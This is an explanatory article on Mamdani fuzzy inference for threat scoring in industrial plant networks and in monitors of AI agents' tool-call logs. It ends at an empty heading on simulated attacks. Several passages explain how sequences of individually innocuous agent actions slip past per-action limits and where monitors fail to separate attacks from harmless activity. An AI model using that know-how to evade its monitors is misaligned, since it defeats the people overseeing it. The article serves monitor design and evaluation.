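# Fuzzy inference for threat scoring in industrial systems and AI agents

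## Crisp rules, fuzzy sets and Mamdani inference

Fuzzy inference computes a graded answer from if-then rules that people write in ordinary words. Engineers first used it in the 1970s to control machines, and later to monitor industrial plant networks for intruders. A rule for detecting intruders might read "if the pressure deviation is raised and the network latency is raised, then the threat is high". The result is a threat score, a number for how suspicious a reading, an action or a session looks. A conventional rule on the same measurements either raises an alarm or doesn't.

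Interest in graded scoring comes from attacks that stay within every limit. *HySecTwin* (Holmes, Moshin and colleagues, 2026), a design for monitoring industrial systems, describes two kinds. An attacker can falsify a sensor reading so that it drifts slowly, or cause several small disturbances at once. For example, a plant's pressure might fluctuate slightly while messages on its network arrive moderately late. Either could be an ordinary fault, but together they might mean that someone is intercepting and altering traffic between the controller and its instruments. Suppose, for illustration, that the plant's rules raise an alarm when pressure strays 10% from its set value or when messages take 200 milliseconds longer than usual. A 7% deviation and a 140-millisecond delay would not raise an alarm, even together.

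AI agents pose the same problem. They are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a database or a browser. An agent might read a configuration file, compress a folder and then contact an unfamiliar address. Software developers do all three every week, and a monitor that checks each action against a separate limit would allow them.

Advocates of fuzzy scoring often make three claims together, but evidence for one does not support the others. The first is that grading detects attacks that yes-or-no rules miss. The second is that grading ranks cases better, which would help with routing, the choice of whether to allow an action, ask for confirmation, send it back for revision or block it. The third is that people can check a set of worded rules more easily than they can check a trained model.

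### Limits, logs and rule engines

A monitor for an industrial system analyzes telemetry, the stream of measurements and status messages the system sends about itself. For an AI agent, the equivalent is the action log, a record of the agent's tool calls with their arguments, results and times. The simplest monitor for either is a list of crisp rules. Each condition in a crisp rule, such as "pressure deviation above 10%", is either true or false.

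A rule engine is software that applies such rules through a procedure called forward chaining. It compares the known facts with the conditions of every rule. When all of a rule's conditions hold, the engine fires the rule and adds its conclusion to the facts. The new fact may satisfy the remaining conditions of another rule, so the engine repeats the cycle until no more rules fire.

Holmes and colleagues run their own crisp rules on an engine of this kind. Its facts are values such as a traffic rate of 850 packets per second or a firmware status of "degraded", and it outputs 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. An operator who receives an alarm can trace it to a specific rule, which matters in regulated plants.

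Two rates measure how well a monitor performs. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real attacks that it flags, so flagging 40 of 50 attacks gives 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, so flagging 20 of 1,000 gives 2%. *Fuzzy Logic Based Anomaly Detection for Embedded Network Security Cyber Sensor* (Linda, Manic and colleagues, 2011) uses the term "false positive rate" for the false alarm rate. In place of the detection rate, it uses the false negative rate, which is the share of attacks missed, or 100% minus the detection rate.

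Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other. Lowering the pressure limit from 10% to 6% would catch the reading of 7%, but the monitor would also flag every harmless swing between 6% and 10%. A graded score does not remove this trade-off, because somebody still has to choose the score at which the monitor acts.

### Fuzzy sets

*Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965) starts from the observation that many classes people reason with, such as tall men or numbers much greater than 1, have no sharp boundary. A fuzzy set represents such a class with a membership function, which gives each object a grade between 0 and 1. For numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a grade of 0 for the number 1, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. An ordinary set is the special case in which every grade is either 0 (not a member) or 1 (a member).

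A linguistic term is a word with a fuzzy set attached to it. The plant needs two terms for each measurement, "normal" and "raised". Write p for the pressure deviation in per cent and l for the added latency in milliseconds. One reasonable choice of membership functions is this:

| Term | Grade for pressure deviation p | Grade for added latency l |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 1 − p/10, and 0 from 10% upwards | 1 − l/200, and 0 from 200 ms upwards |
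| raised | 0 up to 4%, then (p − 4)/6, and 1 from 10% upwards | 0 up to 80 ms, then (l − 80)/120, and 1 from 200 ms upwards |

"Normal" falls in a straight line from 1 at zero to 0 at the old crisp limit. "Raised" rises from 0 at 4% or 80 milliseconds to 1 at the limit. The terms overlap, so a deviation of 5% is normal to degree 0.5 and raised to degree 0.17. The two degrees need not add up to 1.

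An engineer who knows the process proposes numbers such as 4% and 80 milliseconds, or somebody fits them to past data; the theory does not supply them. Zadeh described the grades in the example above as precise but subjective, and the same is true of these numbers. The crisp rule also required judgement, but only for one number per measurement. The fuzzy version needs one number for where each slope begins and another for where it ends.

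Zadeh also defined operations on fuzzy sets. An object's grade in the intersection of two sets ("A and B") is the smaller of its two grades, its grade in the union ("A or B") is the larger, and its grade in the complement ("not A") is 1 minus its grade in A. When all grades are 0 or 1, these definitions reduce to ordinary logic.

A grade describes how well a word fits a known value, not how likely an event is, and Zadeh called the notion of a fuzzy set "completely nonstatistical in nature". A 50% chance of rain tomorrow becomes rain or no rain by tomorrow night, but if a known pressure counts as "raised" to degree 0.5, learning more about it doesn't change that grade. A threat score of 0.56 therefore does not mean a 56% chance of attack. To turn it into a probability, somebody would have to count how often readings with that score turned out to be attacks.

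In the 1965 paper, Zadeh suggested setting two levels on the grade of membership. An object above the upper level belongs to the set, one below the lower level does not, and one between them has an indeterminate status. A monitor routes cases the same way when it blocks those above one score, allows those below a lower one and refers the rest to a person.

### The steam engine

Zadeh had pattern recognition and information processing in mind for fuzzy sets. About ten years later, at Queen Mary College in London, Mamdani and Assilian applied them to machinery, turning an operator's rules of thumb into automatic control of a model steam engine. They describe the work in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1999), a reprint of their 1975 paper.

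Gaines and Shaw (1985), in *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems*, recount that the project was originally a study of learning controllers, but a controller starting from nothing failed to learn before the engine ran out of water. The researchers therefore gave it verbal rules as a starting point and used Zadeh's sets to translate the words into numbers. Without any learning, these rules compared favourably with a conventional controller tuned for best performance, and learning only produced worse strategies.

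Assilian's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Real Dynamic Systems*, lists eleven rules for the heater and eleven for the throttle, with terms such as "positive big" and "negative small". One rule cuts the heat by a large amount if the pressure is far too high and is not already falling fast. On the first run, the pressure climbed well but wandered after reaching its target. Assilian had the program print which rules had contributed to each action, traced the trouble to three heater rules, and rewrote them. This is some early evidence that people can check fuzzy rules, although Assilian had also written these rules.

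### Five steps on one reading

Engineers now call this method Mamdani inference, meaning fuzzy inference in which both the conditions and the conclusions of the rules are fuzzy sets. *Fuzzy Logic Toolbox* (2005), a software manual, divides it into five steps. The plant with a 7% pressure deviation and 140 milliseconds of added latency illustrates all five.

Two measurements with two terms each, normal and raised, give four combinations, and a rule assigns a threat level to each. The threat is high if both measurements are raised, medium if only one is, and low if both are normal. The number of rules is the product of the numbers of terms, so it grows quickly. *Knowledge-Based Control Systems*, a set of lecture notes from TU Delft, gives an example with three inputs of five terms each, which takes 125 rules. Splitting that rule base into two smaller ones, with the output of one feeding the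 other, reduces the total to 50 but introduces an intermediate quantity that may have no direct measurement to check it against.

Fuzzification replaces each measurement with its grades. A deviation of 7% is normal to degree 1 − 7/10 = 0.3 and raised to degree (7 − 4)/6 = 0.5. A latency of 140 milliseconds gives the same two grades.

Next comes the word "and". Mamdani inference takes it as the minimum, so a rule holds only as strongly as its weakest condition:

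| Pressure | Latency | Threat | Strength of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| raised (0.5) | raised (0.5) | high | 0.5 |
| raised (0.5) | normal (0.3) | medium | 0.3 |
| normal (0.3) | raised (0.5) | medium | 0.3 |
| normal (0.3) | normal (0.3) | low | 0.3 |

All four rules fire at once, each to its own degree. In a crisp system, only "both normal" would fire, since neither measurement has reached its limit.

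Using the minimum is a convention. TU Delft lists two common alternatives, the product of the grades and the Łukasiewicz form, which adds the grades, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. For two conditions at 0.5, the minimum gives 0.5, the product 0.25 and the Łukasiewicz form 0. With the Łukasiewicz form, none of the four rules would fire on this reading, so the system would produce no score. Using the product instead of the minimum would change the final score by only about 0.01. One argument for the minimum is that stating the same condition twice has no effect, whereas with the product it weakens the rule.

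The conclusions are also fuzzy sets, drawn on a threat scale from 0 to 1. "Low" is a triangle that peaks at 0 and falls to zero at 0.5. "Medium" peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends of the scale. "High" rises from zero at 0.5 to a peak at 1. In the third step, each rule clips its triangle at a height equal to the rule's strength, which is 0.5 for "high" and 0.3 for "medium" and "low". Some software also lets a designer give each rule a weight between 0 and 1. In MathWorks' *Fuzzy Inference Process*, this weight is applied to the rule's strength before clipping. The weight is usually 1, which has no effect.

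The method combines the clipped triangles by laying them over one another and keeping the highest edge at every point. The resulting outline is level at 0.3 from the left end of the scale to 0.65, rises along the slope of "high" to 0.5 at 0.75, and stays at that height to the right end. The two medium rules clip the same triangle at the same height, so together they have the same effect as one. The order of the rules does not affect the result. Assilian saw this as a practical advantage, because one can add or delete a rule without rearranging the rest.

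In symbols, if rule i has the conditions A_i on pressure and B_i on latency and the conclusion C_i, the height of the outline at a threat level z is

μ(z) = max over i of min[ A_i(p), B_i(l), C_i(z) ].

What remains is to turn this outline into one number, a step known as defuzzification. The usual choice is the centre of area, the point at which a piece of card cut to the outline would balance:

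score = ∫ z μ(z) dz ÷ ∫ μ(z) dz.

The outline here has three parts. The level part on the left has an area of 0.195 and its centre at 0.325. The sloping part has an area of 0.040 and its centre at about 0.704. The level part on the right has an area of 0.125 and its centre at 0.875. Multiplying each area by its centre and adding the products gives 0.201, and dividing that by the total area of 0.36 gives a threat score of 0.56.

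Assilian's steam engine controller took the action at the highest peak of the outline, or the midpoint if there were two equal peaks or a flat top, rather than the centre of area. TU Delft warns that with Mamdani inference this kind of rule makes the output move in steps. In the plant, with the pressure deviation held at 7%, the midpoint rule's score jumps from 0.50 to 0.84 as latency rises past 125 milliseconds, because the highest part of the outline switches from "medium" to "high". The centre of area changes smoothly there, passing through about 0.51. That is a good reason to prefer it, since the main appeal of fuzzy inference is that it avoids sharp edges.

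### Rules that end in a formula

*Fuzzy identification of systems and its applications to modeling and control* (Takagi and Sugeno, 1985) introduced the main alternative to Mamdani's scheme. It keeps the fuzzy conditions but replaces the fuzzy conclusion with a linear formula, so a rule might read "if pressure is raised and latency is raised, then threat = a·p + b·l + c". The output is the average of the formulas' results, weighted by the strengths of the rules, so there is no need to clip triangles or measure their area. In the simplest version each formula is a constant. With 0 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high, the reading of 7% and 140 milliseconds scores (0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0) ÷ 1.4, or 0.57. The two medium rules now count separately, as TU Delft points out for rules that share a conclusion. The constants are easy to estimate from data. The textbook chapter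 *Takagi–Sugeno Fuzzy Systems* describes such systems as more general than Mamdani's but less intuitive. A control-room operator can question the conclusion "the threat is high" more easily than a coefficient of 0.043.

### What the scores do near a limit

Running several readings through the Mamdani version shows what the rules have actually built.

| Pressure deviation | Added latency | Crisp rules | Fuzzy score |
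|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 ms | silent | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0 ms | silent | 0.35 |
| 7% | 0 ms | silent | 0.47 |
| 12% | 0 ms | alarm | 0.50 |
| 7% | 140 ms | silent | 0.56 |
| 20% | 400 ms | alarm | 0.83 |

Grading gives the mixed reading, which the crisp rules do not flag, a higher score than a pressure deviation of 7% alone, as advocates of grading want. But a crisp rule for the pair, such as "pressure above 6% and latency above 120 milliseconds", would also flag the reading, so the example explains how grading works but does not establish whether it detects more than crisp rules.

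An operator who treats the score as an even scale of danger will misread it. A perfectly quiet plant scores 0.17 and one far over both limits scores 0.83, because the centre of a triangle never lies at its tip. With no added latency, the score climbs from 0.19 to 0.35 as the pressure deviation goes from 4% to 5%, but only from 0.498 to 0.500 between 9% and 12%. It is therefore most sensitive where "raised" has only just begun to apply, and almost flat across the limit that engineers specified. TU Delft notes that centre-of-area defuzzification distorts the output in a way that depends on the shapes of the conclusion sets.

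The more serious problem is that the scores rank the readings in the wrong order. A deviation of 12%, which breaches a hard limit, scores 0.50, below the 0.56 of two mild deviations. A deviation of 50% with normal latency would also score 0.50, because under the rules one raised measurement is a medium threat, and membership in "raised" cannot exceed 1. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 0.55 would flag the two mild deviations and miss the breach.

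Every use of such a score requires choosing that cut-off. Linda and colleagues apply a fixed cut-off to a graded measure of how well network traffic fits the rules for normal behaviour. *An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) uses nine Mamdani rules to pick relevant passages from medical papers, with a cut-off that varies by document. It is the score that 85% of the document's passages fall below, or 0.4 if that is higher. This may suit a reviewer who wants the best passages of each paper. In a plant, a relative cut-off of this kind would flag the worst readings of a quiet day and could miss some serious ones on a bad day.

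Adding the rule "if the pressure deviation is over 10%, then the threat is high" would only just repair the order. At 12% this rule fires at full strength, but so does the old rule for medium threat, so the outline contains both triangles uncut. Their combined centre lies at 0.58, barely above the score for the two mild deviations. Mamdani inference blends a general rule with its exception, whereas a person would apply only the exception. TU Delft shows the same weakness in motor control, where a rule meant to keep the output away from small values fails to do so and distorts the output elsewhere. Rewriting the medium rules would fix this case, but every further hard limit would require similar changes, making the rule base more complex and harder to read.

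Designers therefore tend to use crisp rules for hard limits and run fuzzy rules alongside them. In Holmes and colleagues' system, both sets of rules work from the same facts, with crisp rules for explicit violations and fuzzy rules for ambiguous and gradual cases. They expect the crisp rules to catch obvious violations with no false alarms, which is too optimistic, because a stuck valve can push the pressure past the 10% limit without any attacker. A crisp alarm shows only that a limit was broken, but for a hard safety limit that is usually enough. A 12% deviation raises an alarm whatever its fuzzy score, so the score is needed only for readings that break no limit.

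## What theory says graded scores can add

Any fuzzy monitor with an alarm cut-off gives the same alarms as some crisp, yes-or-no rule. If an operator sets the cut-off at a threat score of 0.55, it splits all possible readings into those that raise an alarm and those that don't, and a crisp rule can make the same split. Grading therefore can't catch an attack that every possible crisp rule would miss. The remaining question is how hard the equivalent crisp rule would be to write directly.

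### The crisp rule behind a fuzzy alarm

For the plant with two measurements, a crisp rule can easily be written to closely match the graded score's alarms. The readings that score at least 0.55 under the four Mamdani rules form something close to a rectangle. When the added latency is 200 milliseconds or more, the alarm begins at a pressure deviation of about 6.3%. When the deviation is 10% or more, the alarm begins at an added latency of about 127 milliseconds. The crisp rule "pressure deviation above 6.3% and added latency above 127 milliseconds" gives the same alarms except near the corner, where readings that are marginal on both measurements have to reach about 6.9% and 138 milliseconds to trigger the graded alarm.

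*How Good Are Fuzzy If-Then Classifiers?* (Kuncheva, 2000) proves an exact version of this for fuzzy classifiers that pick the conclusion with the most support instead of computing a centre of area. If the rule table covers every combination of terms, such a classifier is a crisp lookup table with rectangular cells, whatever the shape of the membership functions. The cell edges lie where the curves of neighbouring terms cross. In the plant, "normal" and "raised" cross at 6.25% and 125 milliseconds, so a lookup table with those two limits gives every reading the same threat level as the fuzzy classifier does. Replacing straight slopes with bell curves, or the minimum with the product, doesn't change these levels as long as the crossing points stay the same.

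The fuzzy score detects more attacks than the original limits of 10% and 200 milliseconds because it raises the alarm sooner, but tighter crisp limits could do the same. A fair comparison therefore holds the false alarm rate equal. Suppose, for illustration, that the original limits catch 50% of attacks with false alarms on 0.2% of harmless readings, and that the fuzzy score catches 70% with false alarms on 2%. Grading has an advantage only if the crisp limits, tightened until their false alarm rate is also 2%, still catch fewer than 70% of attacks.

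The usual graph for this comparison is the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies it to intruders on computer networks. The curve runs from a monitor that never raises an alarm, where both rates are 0, to one that always does, where both are 1. Moving the cut-off on a fuzzy score traces one such curve, and moving a set of crisp limits up and down together traces another. At a given false alarm rate, the fuzzy score detects more only if its curve is higher there.

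### Order, smoothness and curved boundaries

The clearest benefit of graded scores is that they rank cases, which a cut-off does not. An analyst with time for twenty alarms needs the twenty worst, but a rule engine that outputs only 0 or 1 can't rank the alarms it raises. In *Does machine learning need fuzzy logic?*, Hüllermeier (2015) grants this advantage to fuzzy decision trees. An ordinary decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, gives many cases the same score, while a fuzzy tree produces finer scores that can help with ranking.

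Crisp systems can also rank readings, for instance by dividing each measurement by its limit and adding the results. The sum is 1.4 for the reading of 7% and 140 milliseconds, and 0.5 for a deviation of 5% alone. A test of whether fuzzy scores rank well should compare them with a simple sum like this.

Grading also removes the jump at the limit. With a gauge that is accurate to 0.2%, a true deviation of 10% can read as 9.9% or 10.1%, so a crisp alarm switches on and off while the fuzzy score barely changes. Applying a cut-off to the score brings the jump back, at 0.55. Smoothness is useful where the score is used directly, such as to order a queue that staff work through from the top. It is even more useful in a controller like Mamdani and Assilian's, where the output sets a valve.

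A few fuzzy rules can also produce a curved boundary. Kuncheva's example has two classes of points on a plane, one clustered around (4, 2) and the other spread evenly. The best boundary between them is a circle of radius 2.15, and two fuzzy rules reproduce it: "if x is about 4 and y is about 2, then class 1" and "if x is anything and y is anything, then class 2". A table of rectangular cells would need a great many cells to approximate the circle, but one crisp condition on the distance from the centre reproduces it exactly. Kuncheva also shows that two fuzzy rules can match any boundary of the form y = f(x), but the construction builds the membership functions from f, so the designer must already know the boundary.

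A more general result often appears in defence of fuzzy systems, the universal approximation theorem. For every continuous function g on a closed and bounded region, and for every margin ε > 0, there is a fuzzy system F with a finite number of rules such that

|F(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

Kuncheva gives the proof for rules with bell-shaped membership functions and constant outputs, using the Stone-Weierstrass theorem. The theorem covers any family of continuous functions that meets three conditions. Sums, products and constant multiples of its members must also belong to the family, some member must take different values at any two distinct points, and at every point at least one member must be nonzero. Functions in such a family can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Alimi and colleagues list several proofs for Mamdani systems.

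The theorem proves that a suitable set of rules exists, but not how to find it or how many rules it takes. In threat scoring, g would be the ideal threat function, which nobody has. Each rule in the proof also has its own fuzzy sets and takes the form "if the reading is like example 17", so the rules lose the shared vocabulary of "normal" and "raised". Kosko (1998) notes that neural networks have the same approximation property, and Kuncheva shows that crisp lookup tables can also approximate any classification boundary. The theorem therefore doesn't show that fuzzy rules detect threats better than crisp ones.

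### Adding up weak signals

The standard fuzzy operators do not accumulate evidence, although advocates often recommend fuzzy rules for attacks that leave many faint traces. If ten log entries are each suspicious to degree 0.3, their maximum and minimum are both 0.3, the same as for a single entry. Likewise, ten Mamdani rules that each support "high" at strength 0.3 have no more effect than one.

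Another fuzzy "or", the probabilistic sum, does accumulate grades. It combines two grades a and b as a + b − ab, and many grades as 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ).

| Signals at 0.3 | Maximum | Probabilistic sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.97 |

The sum treats the signals as independent, so a harmless software installation that writes ten odd lines to the log scores 0.97. The score also rises with session length. Sixty actions that are each suspicious to degree 0.05 reach 0.95, so every long working session ends up looking like an attack. A designer can avoid both operators by counting first and then writing a rule about the count, such as "if many mildly suspicious actions occurred in the past hour", but a crisp rule can use the same count.

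Elkan (1994) raised this weakness, among others, in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, an attack on the theory published with more than a dozen replies. In his example, the evidence that a melon is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside has strength 0.8. The minimum gives 0.5 for "watermelon", although anybody who knows melons would take the two signs as reinforcing each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that probability behaves no better, since the probability of "A and B" can never exceed that of A or B alone. That is true, but it concerns whether the melon has both properties. Elkan was asking how strongly the two signs together point to a watermelon, which is the kind of question a threat monitor has to answer.

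There may be no single operator that is right for every case. In a reply to Elkan, Chandrasekaran reports from experience with medical diagnosis systems that experts combined two symptoms differently depending on the disease. Chandrasekaran also describes an experiment by Cooper and Clancey on Mycin, an early diagnosis program whose rules carried graded certainties. They made the grades much coarser, and the program solved its cases as well as before, because its conclusions depended on extensive medical knowledge and hardly at all on fine differences in certainty. One could run the same check on a threat monitor by rounding its grades to three or four levels before crediting its success to grading.

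### Slow drift needs memory

A falsified sensor value that creeps upwards is a different problem, because each reading on its own is unremarkable. Elkan observes that most fuzzy controllers keep no internal state, and a score computed from the current reading has the same limitation. Factory quality control has had a remedy since the 1950s in the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Write xₜ for the deviation at time t. Starting from S₀ = 0, the monitor computes

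Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is the amount of deviation that the engineer accepts as ordinary. Anything above it accumulates, and anything below it drains the sum back towards zero. With k = 2% and h = 10%, a slow drift might go like this:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation xₜ (%) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
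| Sum Sₜ (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The alarm comes at the eighth reading, though no reading has passed half of the plant's 10% limit. With normal latency, the Mamdani score never rises above 0.35 in the same period. An engineer could feed the sum into a fuzzy rule ("if the accumulated deviation is large"), but the detection would still come from adding up deviations over time. CUSUM also misses an attacker who holds the deviation at 2%, because that adds nothing to the sum. Lowering k to catch this attacker brings more false alarms.

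### Cases with identical features

If an attack and a harmless case have the same recorded features, any scoring method gives them the same score, because the score depends only on those features. For example, an administrator might copy a customer database to a new backup server, and a thief with the administrator's password might do the same. The log would show the same command, folder and kind of destination for both. If 10 of 1,000 such entries are thefts, the monitor can either flag them all and raise 990 false alarms, or flag none and miss all 10 thefts. Giving all 1,000 entries a score of 0.4 would not help anyone find the 10 thefts. Some attacks on AI agents also have the same recorded features as harmless activity.

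The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with given features. Kuncheva shows that one type of fuzzy classifier is equivalent to a well-known statistical method whose error rate approaches the Bayes error as the number of examples grows without limit. Fuzzy rules can therefore match any other classifier in principle, but they cannot do better than the Bayes error. They can also lose distinctions that the raw data contain. For example, the plant's rules give pressure deviations of 12% and 50% the same score. Separating cases that overlap on the existing features requires another measurement, such as whether somebody approved the transfer.

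### How the rule table grows

Each added measurement multiplies the number of rules in the table by the number of terms that measurement has. Nine inputs with two terms each need 2⁹ = 512 rules. With three terms each ("low", "medium" and "high"), they need 3⁹ = 19,683, which would take an engineer about 330 hours to write at one rule a minute. *Additive Fuzzy Systems* (2018) still describes this exponential growth as a problem of fuzzy systems with finitely many rules.

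The usual reply is a hierarchical system, which splits the table into small rule bases that feed one another. If each step takes two inputs and every input has three terms, nine measurements need eight steps of nine rules each, or 72 rules in all. In another of the replies to Elkan, Berenji cites a helicopter controller and a three-link balancing pendulum as fuzzy systems with several levels. But each step passes on only one number, so a later rule cannot distinguish between two combinations that received the same intermediate score. The system may therefore miss a dangerous combination of the first, fifth and ninth inputs unless the designer has grouped those three together.

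Designers can also leave out most of the rule table. Elkan found that deployed fuzzy controllers typically had fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20. Berenji attributes this to fuzzy sets, because each term covers a wide range of values and the system interpolates between rules. Interpolation works when the output changes gradually between the situations the rules describe, as it tends to in machine control. But an attack can depend on one particular combination of inputs in the part of the table the designers left out.

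### Whether a degree can stand in for a probability

The dispute over what fuzzy degrees mean predates their use in security. De Silva and Attikiouzel, replying to Elkan, argue for probability using the example of an air crash. Nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived, so one might give "John Doe is alive" a truth value of 0.5. "John Doe is dead" then gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Under the minimum rule for "and", "John Doe is both dead and alive" also gets 0.5, when it should get 0. De Silva and Attikiouzel cite the physicist Richard Cox's result that probability is essentially the only consistent way to reason with numerical degrees of belief, and conclude that a machine meant to reason like a person must use probability.

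Dubois, Prade and Smets reject the starting point. Under the heading "Partial truth is not uncertainty", they separate degrees of truth, such as how far a man of 1.75 metres counts as tall, from uncertainty about facts, such as whether John Doe is alive. He either is or isn't, but nobody knows which, and the minimum and maximum were never meant for such questions. They handle uncertain facts with possibility theory, a related calculus built on fuzzy sets. In complete ignorance, "alive" and "dead" both have possibility 1, since nothing rules out either, and "both dead and alive" has possibility 0.

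This answers the air crash example, but threat scores remain a problem. Whether the pressure is raised is a matter of degree, like tallness, but whether somebody is attacking the plant has a yes-or-no answer, like whether John Doe survived. A fuzzy threat rule starts from statements of degree, yet people read its output as a statement about whether an attack is happening. "The threat is high to degree 0.5" is defensible only as a description of how closely a reading matches the rule-writer's idea of a serious situation.

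Elkan's own paper became known for a theorem that assumes "and", "or" and "not" follow Zadeh's definitions and logically equivalent statements have equal truth values. If "not (A and not B)" counts as equivalent to "B, or neither A nor B", then any two statements must have truth values that are equal or add up to 1, which leaves only two values on the graded scale. Dubois and colleagues showed that these expressions are not equivalent in fuzzy logic, because when A is 0 and B is 0.5, the first is 1 and the second is 0.5. Ruspini added that the equivalence tacitly assumes the classical law that every statement is either true or false, which fuzzy logic deliberately rejects. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) later revisited the matter with simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*. The critics have the stronger argument, and the theorem is no reason to avoid a fuzzy threat score.

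Elkan's argument from practice is stronger. Elkan searched a database of 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of a deployed expert system (a program for tasks such as diagnosis or scheduling) that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Nearly all the successes were controllers. Elkan attributed their success to features that other numerical rule systems could share: few rules, no long chains of inference, and numbers that engineers repeatedly tune against the machine's behaviour. Zadeh, as well as Dubois and colleagues, named counterexamples, including the medical system Cadiag-2. Elkan called that work impressive but maintained that most of the systems named supported the original claim. Mamdani said that the success of fuzzy control could not prove the theory right and did not need to. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy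 Logic*, rejects the distinction between controllers and expert systems as unfounded, but agrees that defenders of fuzzy logic need to explain why it suits vagueness and uncertainty.

Monitoring threats is more like diagnosis than like running a steam engine. A steam engine's operator can see within minutes whether a rule works and correct a badly chosen number. A plant may go years without a confirmed attack, and during that time the numbers behind "high threat" go uncorrected. Zadeh conceded part of this point in the reply, writing that control deals mainly with imprecision, whereas knowledge-based systems face both imprecision and uncertainty.

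Degrees can be tested if we treat them as probabilities that somebody would use the word. Elkan suggests reading "1.80 metres is tall to degree 0.7" as a 70% probability that somebody would call a person of that height tall. An engineer could measure the grade for "raised" by asking a hundred operators whether they would call a 7% deviation raised. If fifty say yes, the grade is 0.5. This would give the inputs an empirical basis, but it would not measure how often attackers cause such deviations.

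Two decades after Elkan, Hüllermeier raised a similar objection from within fuzzy machine learning. Papers in the field often leave unclear what kind of uncertainty a membership degree expresses, which makes fuzzy predictions hard to check against data. Most fuzzy classifiers take ordinary inputs and return ordinary labels, so their advantage over other methods is often hard to see. Their extra flexibility can improve accuracy, but a more flexible conventional model could do the same, and either may overfit the training data. Hüllermeier found no clear case that machine learning needs fuzzy logic, though possibility theory and related theories might help express ignorance due to a lack of data.

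### When attacks are rare

The difference between a degree and a probability has practical consequences because attacks are rare. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is an attack, and that a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. In a million actions, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

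Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94%. Bayes' formula gives the same result:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.95) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0094.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift the share of real alarms only to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a hundredth of its original value. Axelsson reached the same conclusion using a hypothetical office network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even with perfect detection, only about 2% of alarms are real at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, and the share reaches two thirds only when the rate falls to 1 in 100,000. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

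A fuzzy score does not depend on how common attacks are. The plant's mixed reading scores 0.56 whether intruders try the network every day or have never tried it, though the probability of an attack would be very different in each case. An operator who reads a score of 0.9 as "90% likely" could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Calibrating the score against past cases can correct this, but if one action in 10,000 is an attack, collecting 100 attacks means labelling about a million actions.

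Ranking the alarms becomes more valuable under these conditions. Staff with time to check 100 of the 10,094 alarms would find about one attack if they picked at random. If a score placed real attacks near the top, they could find dozens in the same number of checks, even if the scores couldn't be read as probabilities. This is the best theoretical case for grading, and it depends entirely on how well the score ranks real attacks above false alarms.

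*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle way between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Another option is a second check on the flagged cases. If it also has a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, about 90 real attacks and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half of the alarms are real. This assumes that the two checks err independently. A second score computed from the same features would repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

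## Experiments on industrial testbeds

A testbed is a small working copy of an industrial system that researchers can attack without endangering a real plant. Because they launch the attacks themselves, they know which readings come from attacks and can count both missed attacks and false alarms. This makes testbeds useful for checking whether fuzzy scoring detects more attacks than crisp rules at the same false alarm rate. Holmes and colleagues designed HySecTwin, which pairs a rule engine with a fuzzy scorer. They compared the full system with the rule engine alone, but only on how fast each raised an alarm.

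### A lighting network and its digital twin

The testbed is a smart lighting system like one an office building might have. Lamps and sensors for light, temperature and humidity exchange messages over a low-power radio network. The lamps turn on in dark rooms, dim as daylight increases, and go to full brightness when many people are present.

Every message also updates a digital twin, a software copy of the system that holds the current state of each device. The twin runs on Eclipse Ditto, an open-source platform, and has two channels. One carries live data to the monitor, and the other keeps a synchronized copy for later analysis and simulated attacks. The monitor can use the twin to compare devices without interacting with the lamps. A further layer translates each manufacturer's field names into a standard vocabulary, so one rule can cover every make of lamp.

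The crisp rules run on durable_rules, an engine that stores partial matches so it doesn't need to recheck every rule for each new message. The FuzzyLite library turns the same facts into membership grades and combines them into a score between 0 and 1 for how compromised the system appears. The monitor then outputs 1 if the score reaches a cut-off θ and 0 otherwise, so some crisp rule could reproduce its alarms. The scores also fall into low, medium and high bands, which might help with routing. Holmes and colleagues do not report how many readings fell into each band, or whether attacks scored higher than harmless activity.

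### The simulated attacks

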